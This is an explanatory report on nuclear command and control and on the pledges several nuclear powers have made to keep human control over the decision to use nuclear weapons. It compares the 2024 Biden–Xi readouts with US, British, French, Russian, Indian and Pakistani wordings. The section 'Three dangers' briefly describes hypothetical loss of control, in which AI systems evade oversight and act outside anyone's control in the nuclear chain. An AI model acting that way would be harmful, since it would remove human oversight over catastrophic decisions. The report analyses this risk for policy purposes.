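# Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons: the promise nuclear powers have made about AI, and what it leaves out

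## How is a decision to use nuclear weapons made, and where could AI enter it?

The human-control pledge is a state's statement that humans, not artificial intelligence (AI), will control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The presidents of the United States and China affirmed this principle together in Lima in November 2024, and Britain, France and Russia have each made some similar statement. The pledge covers only that decision, though the decision depends on a long chain of people and machines, and some of the dangers AI may bring have little to do with who gives the order.

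The chain is called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. It consists of the people, sensors, computers and links through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and sends and carries out orders. The American one has perhaps 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on NC3. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the rule behind it as "always/never", meaning that the weapons must always work when the president orders their use and must never go off without that order. The two demands are in tension, because every check against an unauthorised launch is one more thing that can fail when the order is genuine.

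Most of what is public about such chains concerns the United States, and other nuclear powers may arrange theirs differently. Time is short in all of them. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on the command of nuclear forces explains that missiles fired from land could reach American territory in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the coast in half that time. For a president to strike back before the attack damaged American weapons or the command system, everything from detection to launch would have to happen within that time. Speed is also the reason American officers give most often for wanting AI in the chain.

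### From warning to launch

The first step is sensing. Satellites pick up the heat of a missile's engines within minutes of launch, and radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain then track the missile through the middle of its flight. Computers have done the first sorting of these signals since the Cold War. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, class today's missile-warning software as rule-based AI, which follows fixed rules instead of patterns learned from data. It identifies a launch and its path, and human operators check the result. Mishra and Reiner also cite Pathfinder, a system at the US and Canadian air defence command (NORAD) that merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture, though their evidence for it is a press report from 2021. These are their firmest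 examples of AI in use. When they discuss other tools, such as image recognition for tracking mobile launchers and submarines, they mix what the software does with what it could do, and they name no system in service.

Officers must next judge whether the signals mean an attack. American practice requires two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as an infrared satellite and a radar, so that a fault in one instrument is not enough to confirm an attack. AI could help distinguish a real missile from space debris or reflected sunlight. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the US military is exploring this use and that the Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile tracks in cluttered data.

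Whether this would make the judgment safer depends on where in the process the software is used. Software that cleans up each stream of data separately leaves the two-source check intact, but software that merges both streams into a single verdict could leave the officers with one source in practice, however many sensors feed it. This is an inference, not a finding about any system in use. Hays raises a related concern that automation built for speed might bypass the sensors that should corroborate a first alarm. He adds that the older warning satellites went through a formal nuclear certification, while the newer constellations of many smaller satellites may supply data to the chain without one, and that nobody has settled how much weight their data should carry.

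If the warning holds up, the military opens a series of conferences over secure lines. The early ones are for assessing the warning data, the next for coordinating a response as the evidence grows stronger, and the last for overseeing the sending of orders. They connect the president with the defence secretary, the country's most senior officer, the command centre in the Pentagon and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces. AI would affect this step indirectly, and Hays sees two possible effects. Clearer warning data might leave more time for discussion and let more people take part. Faster machines might also shorten the time people expect a decision to take, until it is too short for real deliberation. Hays names no AI system that the conferences now use.

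The president then chooses among strike options, most of which planners have drawn up in advance and some of which STRATCOM can adapt to the crisis. American commanders have said openly that they want AI to help at this stage. General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, said in October 2024 that the command was developing AI-enabled tools to support its leaders' decisions. A month later, he said he would like to return to a president with options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours, as the defence news site TWZ reported in *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025). He also wanted help with intelligence and with tracking the state of his own forces. These remarks do not establish that such a tool is in service.

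Software of this kind, called decision support, filters data, assesses threats or ranks options for the people who decide. It plays no part in giving the order itself, but the president may never see an option that the software drops. People are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

The pledge concerns the authorisation step, which in the United States belongs to the president alone. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2024 primer, the president may ask military advisers for counsel, but they must then transmit and implement the order. A military aide stays close by with a briefcase of war plans and communications equipment, and the president proves his identity with codes on a card. He need not act before the missiles land. Hays notes that Washington deliberately leaves it unclear whether it would launch on warning,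 after the first detonations, or only after the whole attack, so the half-hour deadline applies only if the president means to launch before they land. In case no leader is left to ask, Britain's prime minister writes letters to the captains of its nuclear submarines with instructions to follow if all contact is lost.

Handing this step to AI would mean letting a system issue a valid launch order, either on a trigger people had set beforehand or on its own assessment. American officials have ruled that out. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara told the 2025 panel covered by TWZ that a human, the president, would always make the decision. Hays writes that, as of January 2026, the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3. Congress has also stated a policy, in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, that AI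 should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision. None of this binds other countries, and Cortino and Murphy report that no legal framework obliges nuclear-armed states to keep a human in the loop.

Once the president has decided, the Pentagon's command centre and STRATCOM turn the decision into a short encrypted message and send it by several routes at once, including very-low-frequency radio that can reach submarines under water. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command told the same panel that he wanted AI in the next generation of equipment to pick the fastest and most secure path for the message. He said a human operator could not tell which of a great many signals an enemy had compromised. An order that fails to arrive breaks the "always" half of the rule, just as a broken missile would. Hays assigns the middle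 of his three levels of risk to software that reroutes messages if it might accidentally cut out key parts of the decision chain.

In the last step, crews check the message against sealed codes. Two people must independently confirm and act on it, and electronic locks keep most of the weapons from arming without the right code. AI could in principle help verify an order or spot tampering. But Hays points out that the locks' designers meant them to slow the process down so that people have a last chance to intervene. Software tuned for speed would work against that. Officers have publicly described more mundane uses at this stage, such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance, which Mishra and Reiner list among the jobs machine learning already does.

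AI could also enter the nuclear decision process without anyone deciding to put it there. The Pentagon is building AI into a network that links sensors, commanders and weapons for conventional war, and Hays considers the network's tools for detecting threats and sharing information directly relevant to nuclear forces. Some equipment already serves both conventional and nuclear forces. The hardened satellites that would carry a nuclear order, for example, spend most of their time on conventional traffic. A government could keep its promise of human control over the decision even if software bought for another purpose had shaped what the president saw.

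### In, on and out of the loop

Officials usually describe the human role by its place in a "loop". A human is *in the loop* when the system cannot act until a person authorises the action. A human is *on the loop* when the system can act by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Humans are *out of the loop* when the system acts without human involvement. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* takes its meaning of "in the loop" from a 2012 US Defense Department definition of weapons that need an operator to select and authorise specific targets.

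Because of that origin, the vocabulary suits the end of the chain better than the beginning. A missile launch either requires a person's action or it doesn't, but a warning program engages no target. An officer who reads the program's output and passes it up the line counts as being in the loop, even if he can do little to check it. People also use the phrase to mean different things. On the 2025 panel, Gebara used "human in the loop" to mean the president's decision, while Neuman meant someone who makes sure that the data is right. The Arms Control Association finds no agreed definitions or limits for the use of AI tools in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put the principle into practice.

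### Three dangers

A government could give a machine the power to launch nuclear weapons. It might do so because it feared that an enemy would kill its leaders before they could respond, or because it thought humans would be too slow. This danger comes from a deliberate choice about who holds authority, so a government can promise not to make that choice.

An AI system could also mislead the president, who would still give the order through the proper channels but would base it on a false warning or a poor set of options. This could happen without anyone intending it or noticing in time.

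The remaining danger is what specialists call loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is very costly or impossible. This definition follows the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, which treats loss of control as a hypothesis about future systems. It might happen if AI systems became able to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans, among other things, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* on the legal blog Inside Privacy. Nuclear officials have long used the same phrase to mean losing control of a weapon.

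The pledge directly addresses only machines with the power to launch nuclear weapons. A president misled by a faulty warning would still formally control the decision. The US wording is somewhat broader because it also keeps a human in the loop for actions "critical to informing" the president's decision, but it sets no standard for the quality of the information the president receives.

An AI system outside anyone's control would be even further from what the pledge covers, because it could do harm in the nuclear chain without being part of it. Cortino and Murphy warn that AI-enabled cyberattacks by hostile states on parts of NC3 could look like an assault on a country's nuclear capabilities, and that the wrong culprit might be blamed. The same confusion could follow if no state had ordered the intrusion, and then there might be no government able to call it off.

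### The three forums

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as nuclear-weapon states and commits its other members not to acquire such weapons. The members normally meet every five years at a review conference and try to adopt a final document by consensus, so a single objection can block it.

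The five recognised powers, or P5, also hold regular talks, known as the P5 process, about nuclear doctrine, risk reduction and their duties under the treaty. All five must agree to any joint statement.

The First Committee of the UN General Assembly deals with disarmament and international security. Every UN member has one vote, including India and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons but never joined the NPT. The committee can adopt a draft resolution by majority over the objections of the nuclear powers and send it to the full Assembly, but Assembly resolutions on these subjects do not bind states.

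## What did the United States and China agree in November 2024, and where did the wording come from?

The best-known version of the pledge came from outside these forums, at a 90-minute meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in Lima on 16 November 2024. They met during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies, when Biden had two months left in office. They signed nothing and issued no joint text. Each government published its own summary of the meeting, known as a readout, and both readouts contain a sentence on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never made such a statement before, according to MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

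### The two readouts

According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In the preceding sentence, they affirmed that the risks of AI need attention and called for safer systems, more cooperation between countries and "AI for good for all". In the following sentence, they stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI and to develop it prudently.

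China's main readout, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), has the nuclear sentence in almost the same words, with "stressed" in place of "affirmed". It leaves out the sentence on military AI and the words about AI risk and safety, but Beijing had not refused those points. Less than four hours later, the ministry posted *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), in which its spokesperson listed both the nuclear point and the omitted ones among the "common understandings" of the meeting.

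| Point | White House, readout | Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, main readout | Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, later overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | "affirmed the need" | "stressed the need" | "affirmed the need" |
| Dealing with the risks of AI and making it safer | Included | Left out | Included |
| International cooperation and AI for good | Included | Included | Included |
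| Caution in developing military AI | Included | Left out | Included |

The difference between "stressed" and "affirmed" probably means nothing. In the Chinese-language version, which Han and Yang filed for the state news agency Xinhua, the nuclear point has no reporting verb of its own. It is the last clause of a long sentence on AI governance and reads, more or less literally, "should maintain human control over the decision on the use of nuclear weapons". The translators presumably had to supply a verb, and the ministry's two English texts use different ones.

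More importantly, the nuclear sentence does not mention AI in any of the three texts. Readers have to infer the connection from the surrounding sentences. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) added "instead of AI" after "human control", and Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) drew the same contrast. Both readings are fair because the passage is about AI, but the reporters added the contrast themselves.

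### The recommendation of 2021

The idea entered American policy through the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise on the military and security uses of AI. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it. Accounts differ on whether the commission made its recommendation in January or March 2021. The commission's *Draft Final Report* (2021) is dated January, the month the Arms Control Association gives. Doubleday (2021) reported in *National Security Commission on AI approves final report* that the commissioners approved the final version on 1 March, so March is the better date for the recommendation as formal advice to the White House and Congress.

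The wording is in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The commissioners asked the government to affirm "existing U.S. policy that only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". They wanted the statement in the next Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out an administration's nuclear policy, and wanted Washington to press Russia, China and other nuclear-armed states to say the same. They also said that humans, not "an AI-enabled or autonomous system", should make the decision, a contrast missing from the Lima sentence.

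The proposal was deliberately narrow and concerned only the authorisation to use nuclear weapons. In a footnote, the commissioners wrote that AI should help with other parts of nuclear command, such as early warning and comparing readings from several sensors to weed out false alarms.

Although this was already policy, the commissioners thought that announcing it publicly might reduce rivals' fear of a sudden American strike launched by AI and encourage them to make the same promise. They conceded that such promises "would not be verifiable", but argued that they could still be stabilising. The countries faced a "classic prisoner's dilemma", they argued, in which a state that was confident its rivals were not building risky automated command systems would have less reason to build one itself.

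The label "prisoner's dilemma" doesn't quite fit the commissioners' argument. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by cheating even when sure that the other will cooperate, so a promise that nobody can check is worth very little. The commissioners described something closer to what game theorists call an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other. Even an uncheckable promise can help then, because neither side wants to break it and each needs only some reassurance about the other. The case for the pledge therefore depends on whether leaders prefer to keep the decision for themselves. Most leaders probably do, but the commissioners noted an exception in another footnote. Leaders who trusted machines more than people to carry out a launch order would have a reason to automate whatever their rivals did, and a political agreement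 was unlikely to change their minds.

The commission had much less faith in promises about autonomous weapons. Klare (2021), in *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, quotes its view that Russian and Chinese commitments to a ban on them "likely would be empty ones". The commission was thus willing to seek an unverifiable promise about nuclear launch decisions but not about autonomous weapons. Incentives may explain the difference, since an autonomous drone can offer an advantage in battle that a leader would not obviously gain by handing the launch decision to AI.

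Klare was involved himself. On 24 November 2020 the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group where he was a senior fellow, arranged a meeting between arms control experts and representatives of the commission. The experts insisted on human control over all decisions involving nuclear weapons. They also asked for automated "tripwires" in command systems to block any escalation that no human had approved. The Arms Control Association (2023) later wrote that the commission had adopted these recommendations and that its report had then influenced the Nuclear Posture Review. The dates are consistent with that claim, but this is the group's account of its own influence, and the commission may have heard the same advice from others.

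### The Posture Review of 2022

Two Biden administration officials described what happened next in *Nukes and AI*, an interview for ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology. Chris McGuire, a State Department specialist on nuclear arms control, was working at the White House in mid-2021. He recalls suggesting that the United States declare it would not use AI for nuclear decision-making. He says Pentagon staff found the idea weird and wondered why anyone would do that, and that the sentence "slipped into the review almost because they had bigger fish to fry".

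Pranay Vaddi, who was senior director for arms control at the National Security Council, remembers the period similarly. He says people who worked on nuclear weapons were worried about delayed and costly modernisation programmes and the ambitions of China and Russia, and most of them did not see what AI changed. Both men were recalling, years later, something they had helped bring about. But McGuire's story makes the process look bad, which is some reason to believe it.

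The sentence appears in the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, which says that "in all cases" the department will keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. This goes well beyond what the commission had asked for, because "informing" covers the warning data and the list of options, and "executing" covers the transmission of the order and the crews who carry it out.

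This sentence does not mention AI either. It ends a paragraph about the accidental or unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, after assurances that American land-based missiles are not on "hair trigger" alert, that the sensors are good enough to leave the president time to deliberate, and that the United States does not rely on launching while under attack. According to Vaddi, the drafters meant the sentence as a statement about AI, though a reader who did not know the history could take it for one more safeguard against accidents. Because they left the term out, it applies to automation of any kind, including the older rule-based software that already sorts missile warnings.

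Even this broad wording does not keep AI out of the nuclear command chain. Under the 2022 wording, software may help inform the president as long as a person stays in the loop for the critical steps. McGuire says people sometimes misstate the policy as "no AI in NC3", which he calls "profoundly wrong", and he expects AI to greatly benefit early warning.

Vaddi is less reliable on the order of events, because his account doesn't match the published texts. He says the American sentence was the first official policy of its kind among the five recognised nuclear powers, and that Britain and France adopted versions of it later that year. But Britain made its own statement in June 2022, and in August the three governments used the phrase "informing and executing" in a joint paper for the NPT review conference. The Biden administration did not release the public Posture Review until 27 October,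 according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review*.

Vaddi's version could still be right. The NNSA, the agency responsible for American nuclear warheads, confirms that the Pentagon sent Congress a classified Posture Review in March 2022. If that text already contained the sentence, the Americans may have written it first and shared it with their allies, who then helped to publish it before the public review came out. The March version remains classified, so it is still unknown who drafted the sentence first, although the order of publication is clear.

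### Bringing China in

Getting a similar statement from China took a couple of years, according to Vaddi. The commission had noted in 2021 that China had resisted a regular dialogue on strategic security for nearly a decade, and the Pentagon complained in the Posture Review that there had been little progress since, despite "consistent U.S. efforts".

The Biden administration also suggested the idea for all five recognised nuclear powers. In a June 2023 speech to the Arms Control Association, national security adviser Jake Sullivan proposed that the five start by notifying one another of missile launches. Breaking Defense reported that he also listed possible later measures, including keeping a human in the loop for the command, control and use of nuclear weapons.

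Biden and Xi agreed to work together on the safety and risks of AI at their summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the subject. Sullivan described the Lima statement on nuclear weapons as the first the two countries had made, so neither earlier meeting produced one. Both governments mention a "candid and constructive" dialogue on AI in their Lima readouts, but neither explains what part, if any, the Geneva talks played in the sentence on nuclear weapons.

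Two months before Lima, China had declined to endorse the document from a conference on military AI in Seoul. As the Arms Control Association quotes it, that document called for human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, much as the Posture Review had. The sentence China accepted in Lima did not include those words. A reporter in Lima asked Sullivan what had changed since Seoul, but described the Seoul document more narrowly, as a deal against the use of AI in nuclear launches.

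Beijing may have objected to this wording in the Seoul document, but the document dealt with military AI in general, so the objection could have been to another part of it or to the forum. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) mentions "months of reported resistance" before the Lima meeting. When asked whether China's position had changed, Sullivan said only that there had been no such agreement at Woodside and that there was one now.

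In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Sullivan said more about why the Americans had chosen this point. He argued that "you need to start somewhere", with basic principles, and build from there, and he called human control over the decision a "straightforward proposition" to begin with. He was concerned about the long-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field. He did not believe that anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI.

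On this account, the sentence was valuable largely because the two sides had agreed on it. Sullivan called it a foundation for work on nuclear risk reduction, by which he meant the ways states try to avoid mistakes and miscalculations. He distinguished this from arms control, which deals with how many weapons states have and where they deploy them. He was careful not to predict further steps.

### What the shorter sentence leaves out

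Vaddi describes the Lima sentence as "much simpler" and "less expansive" than the American one. Suppose, for example, that software produced a false warning and officers passed it to the president without being able to check it. This would arguably violate the Posture Review, because no human would have been meaningfully in the loop for an action critical to informing the decision. It would not violate the Lima sentence, as long as the president made the decision. Or suppose that a system received a genuine presidential order and fired the missiles with no crew involved. The word "executing" in the Posture Review rules this out, but the Lima sentence doesn't cover what happens after the decision.

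The change from a human "in the loop" to "human control" also matters. "In the loop" requires a person to authorise the action, while "human control" could also describe a person who is only on the loop, and might be stretched to cover someone who only switches the system on. Vaddi mentions the Soviet system known as Dead Hand, or Perimeter, which was meant to make retaliation possible after an attack had destroyed the leadership. A government with a fully automatic system for that purpose could claim that a human controlled the decision by activating it in advance. Neither Washington nor Beijing has defended this reading, but the wording does not clearly rule it out.

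The Posture Review says the United States "will" keep a human in the loop. At Lima, the two presidents affirmed "the need" for human control but did not explicitly say that either country would provide it. The Lima statement also leaves out the Review's phrase about the president's decisions to "terminate", as well as initiate, the use of nuclear weapons.

Yet the Lima sentence is close to the commission's original recommendation that humans authorise any use of nuclear weapons. The Pentagon widened this in 2022 to include the steps before and after. The Lima wording has roughly the original scope but doesn't mention AI. The United States continued to state the wider commitment for itself after obtaining the narrower one from Beijing. The Arms Control Association notes that the Trump administration repeated the wider version in May 2026, in a report for that year's NPT conference, with a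 human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions.

### An agreement of what kind?

Sullivan told reporters that the two leaders had "agreed" on human control and that the American readout would present this as an agreement. The readout used the word "affirmed" instead. Vaddi, who had worked on the policy, later said, "I wouldn't call it an agreement". He did call getting the same sentence into both readouts a win by the standards of US-Chinese arms control diplomacy, and he took it as a sign that the two countries shared the same intent. McGuire adds that the Chinese are rarely willing to say anything about nuclear policy.

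The sentence had some value as a political signal, but it has almost none as a legal commitment. The two governments signed no joint document, and a readout is not legally binding. Neither government defined "human control" or "the decision", so each can decide for itself whether an order given in advance, or authority passed down to a military commander, would count. Neither agreed to report how it uses AI in its nuclear forces, and they set up no procedure for complaints. There was also no guarantee that the understanding would outlast the US administration that negotiated it. When a reporter asked whether Donald Trump's incoming team had given assurances that it would carry the understanding forward, Sullivan answered, "No, obviously not."

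Checking compliance would be hard even if both governments wanted it. An outsider would have to know how each country is building AI into its armed forces, which Vaddi calls "a well-kept secret". Satellite photographs can show a missile silo but not whether a computer in a command post has the authority to issue an order. In 2021, the commission judged that arms control for AI-enabled weapons was "currently technically unverifiable". It urged the Pentagon and the Department of Energy to develop ways for a country to show that such a weapon works as intended without revealing how it operates, but advised Washington to go ahead with the nuclear pledge without waiting for those methods.

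## What have the other nuclear powers promised, and why is there no joint statement of the five?

After the Lima meeting, Russia was the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers that had not publicly promised human control over the use of nuclear weapons. In spring 2026 it came close to doing so in its national report for that year's NPT conference. India and Pakistan have also made statements. The five have never stated the principle together, although it fits into one sentence and each has now published some version of it.

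### The national pledges

Most of the wordings below come from a comparison by the Arms Control Association, last reviewed in July 2026. The final column shows whether each wording covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, the steps that inform or carry out that decision, or only weapons in general.

| State | Date | Document | Words | What they cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | October 2022 | Nuclear Posture Review | "for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" | The decision and the steps before and after it |
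| United States | Fiscal year 2025 | Defence authorisation act, section 1638 | "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Carrying out the decision |
| United States | May 2026 | Report for the NPT conference | "a human 'in the loop' for informing and executing the President's decisions" | The decision and the steps before and after it |
| United Kingdom | June 2022 | Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Nuclear weapons in general |
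| France, with the UK and US | August 2022 | Working paper for the NPT conference | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" | The decision and the steps before and after it |
| Russia | December 2024 | Comment on UN resolution 79/239 | "human control over the operation of weapons systems and military equipment with AI technologies" | Weapons in general |
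| Russia | Spring 2026 | Report for the NPT conference | "decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons" | Nuclear weapons in general; the decision belongs to the president |
| China | November 2024 | Lima readout | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| China | November 2025 | White paper on arms control | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Weapons in general |
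| India | February 2026 | Statement to the Conference on Disarmament | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Decisions about nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan | 2024 or later | Reply to UN resolution 79/239 | "a principle Pakistan supports and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse" | The decision |
| Israel | None found | None found | None found | Nothing |
| North Korea | None found | None found | None found | Nothing |

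Britain was the first to make the promise, and it urged other nuclear-armed states to follow. Its promise holds "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", so the government evidently thought AI might be used there. The "political control" it promises is a looser idea than a human in the loop, because it puts elected leaders in charge of the weapons but leaves open who or what prepares the information they act on. In February 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked about AI in nuclear command. The Ministry of Defence replied that research into the risks of AI in "sensitive applications" was under way, according to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

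The American wording changed slightly in May 2026, when the Trump administration's report dropped the Posture Review's phrase "all actions critical to". This could make the promise stricter, because officials can no longer exempt a step by calling it non-critical. It could also weaken the promise, because one person somewhere in the process might be enough to satisfy it. The drafters may simply have wanted a shorter sentence.

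Section 1638 is the only text in the table that a legislature passed, and it covers a part of the chain that the Lima sentence leaves out.

France has added little to the commitment it made in the paper it submitted with Britain and the United States in 2022. Its report for the 2026 conference recalls that commitment under a heading about control over nuclear weapons and the decision to use them. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023) suggests that the French say so little because they regard the technology as immature and because their debate about deterrence is traditionally conservative, so raising AI can look like a departure from doctrine.

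In its white paper, China calls for humans to "take the ultimate responsibility" and keep "relevant" weapons systems under control, to prevent unauthorised actions. This applies to weapons in general, so the Lima readout is still the more specific Chinese commitment on nuclear use.

In October 2025, Su and colleagues still found no clear official position from Moscow on AI and nuclear weapons. They did find a December 2024 interview with Colonel General Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces. He said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical" because the AI technologies his forces were introducing, even for routine work, still needed more study. Better technology would remove that objection, but he also said that nuclear weapons demanded constant human attention because of their "colossal power", which better software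 would not change.

The Russian report of 2026 is firmer. The English text in Strategic Simplicity's *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a newsletter article about the report, states that the president decides on the use of nuclear weapons. It then promises "decisive human involvement and judgment" and calls this approach "an absolute constant" amid technological progress. The newsletter's author had not seen such a line from Russia before and found it encouraging. Like the two presidents at Lima, the Russians did not use the word AI.

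Two sources word India's promise differently. Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri made it on 24 February 2026 at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva. The Arms Control Association quotes the words in the table, but *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (Ballawar, 2026) quotes Misri as saying that "the decision to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans". The wording in the table is broader, since decisions "regarding" nuclear weapons could include moving them or putting them on alert. Ballawar's version covers only their use, though it is more definite that humans take the decision themselves.

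Pakistan supports the principle but does not quite promise to follow it. In its reply to the UN, it noted that "some states" had committed themselves to meaningful human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and it urged "all nuclear-weapon states" to endorse the idea. In the NPT, "nuclear-weapon states" means the P5, so Pakistan may not have been including itself.

The Arms Control Association lists no statement by Israel or North Korea, and Su and colleagues found no clear official position from either. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it could hardly make a public promise about who will control them. That reason does not apply to North Korea, which published a law on the use of its nuclear forces in 2022.

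### Russia's objection to undefined terms

Russia commented in December 2024 in response to a UN resolution on AI in the military domain. According to the Arms Control Association, which relies on a machine translation, Russia accepted human control over AI-enabled weapons as "an important constraint" and described several ways to exercise it. But it opposed using the term "meaningful human control" in international agreements, along with phrases such as "context-appropriate human control and judgement" and a list of desirable qualities that included predictability and explainability. It argued that international law does not clearly define any of them.

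These terms come from the debate on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. States have discussed these weapons at the UN since 2014, and the debate has made the idea of human control somewhat more specific. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants people to keep significant control over the selection and attack of targets. A 2024 UN report on states' views adds that operators should be able to limit the kind of target, the area and the duration of an attack, and to interrupt the system or switch it off. Little of this applies neatly to a president who has minutes to choose among plans that others drew up years earlier.

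Russia has a point. Su and colleagues conclude that each country has its own understanding of human control, which might mean a human in the loop, on the loop or something else. Other powers also avoid the disputed phrase. For conventional weapons, the Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Britain holds that the human role will vary with the weapon and the circumstances.

Still, the objection is a poor reason to refuse a joint sentence about nuclear weapons. The Lima sentence contains none of the terms that Russia dislikes, and "decisive", the adjective in Russia's own report, is no better defined than "meaningful". Moscow has also argued that it is too early to discuss frameworks for governing AI because states lack a common understanding. This is close to circular, since states would normally reach a common understanding by talking. Su and colleagues mention that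 some analysts think Russia wants to avoid constraints for the sake of military advantage. The two explanations could both be true, since a government that wanted to avoid constraints could cite the lack of definitions as a reason to refuse.

The P5 have also shown that they can define terms together when they want to. In 2011 they approved work on a shared glossary of nuclear terms, and in 2012 they agreed on a plan for a working group led by China. They aimed to submit the result to the 2015 NPT conference. The work was slow, but it dealt with the same kind of problem that Russia now describes.

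### The 2024 Blueprint for Action

France, Britain and the United States (the P3) have tried to win wider support for their 2022 wording. In 2023, the United States was asking other governments to support its Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI. It first wanted the declaration to include a sentence on "human control and involvement" in nuclear use, but dropped the sentence after officials from states without nuclear weapons questioned it. According to Su and colleagues, those officials worried privately that insisting on a human decision to use nuclear weapons might make such a decision seem legitimate.

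In September 2024, the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summit in Seoul produced the *Blueprint for Action*, which China declined to endorse two months before Lima. The document's sentence on nuclear use, as the Arms Control Association quotes it, calls human control "especially crucial" and otherwise repeats the P3's 2022 wording almost exactly.

Four nuclear-armed states endorsed the Blueprint: the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan. The Arms Control Association records no endorsement by Russia, India, Israel or North Korea. Pakistan is the only nuclear-armed state outside the P3 to have accepted the wider wording. It otherwise tends to discuss military AI without connecting it to nuclear weapons, so its endorsement goes further than its statement to the UN. But the Blueprint calls human control crucial, which is weaker than promising it, and does not bind the states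 that endorsed it.

### One case, tested against each wording

Suppose a satellite detects the heat of a rocket engine. An AI system classifies the signal as a missile attack and a second system ranks the possible responses, but no officer checks the classification or the ranking. The president approves the top-ranked option. Software then encodes the order and sends it to the crews without anyone handling the message.

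The Lima sentence permits all of this because the president made the decision. Both versions of India's promise also permit it, at least if "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" does not include the judgment that an attack is under way. The Chinese white paper permits it because a human bears the ultimate responsibility and the order was authorised. Britain's 2022 strategy does too, because an elected leader was in charge of the weapons throughout.

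Russia's report probably allows it as well. Only the president decides, and his approval is decisive in that nothing happens without it. Approving the first item on a list arguably takes little judgment, but the report contains no test for how much judgment he must exercise.

The P3 wording rules out the arrangement because no person took part in the classification and ranking that inform the decision, or in the message that carries it out. The American Posture Review and the Blueprint rule it out too. Britain would therefore be breaking the promise it made in August 2022 while keeping the one it made that June. Section 1638 rules out only the last step, the message, because it requires human action in executing the decision. The president's approval is a positive human action, but it doesn't meet that requirement because it is the decision itself.

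Pakistan's position on the arrangement differs between two texts. The Blueprint, which Pakistan endorsed, excludes it. Under Pakistan's statement to the UN, the answer depends on how one interprets "meaningful", the word that Russia wants to keep out of agreements. A president with a few minutes and no way to question the ranking has formal control, but "meaningful" is meant to require more than that.

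A government that had made the wider promise could keep most of this system. It could seat an officer beside each machine and count that as human involvement, or declare that one of the steps was not "critical". Su and colleagues note that states have not yet fully specified which actions count as critical.

The case is invented, but the nuclear powers are interested in its components. Saltini found that all five value AI for early warning, decision support and communications. In her survey of the literature, Russian experts also saw a potential use for AI in the semi-automatic transmission of launch orders, one of the steps the P3 have promised to keep under human control. These experts were writing in open sources, and their interest does not show that Russia has built or ordered such a system.

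### The official talks among the five

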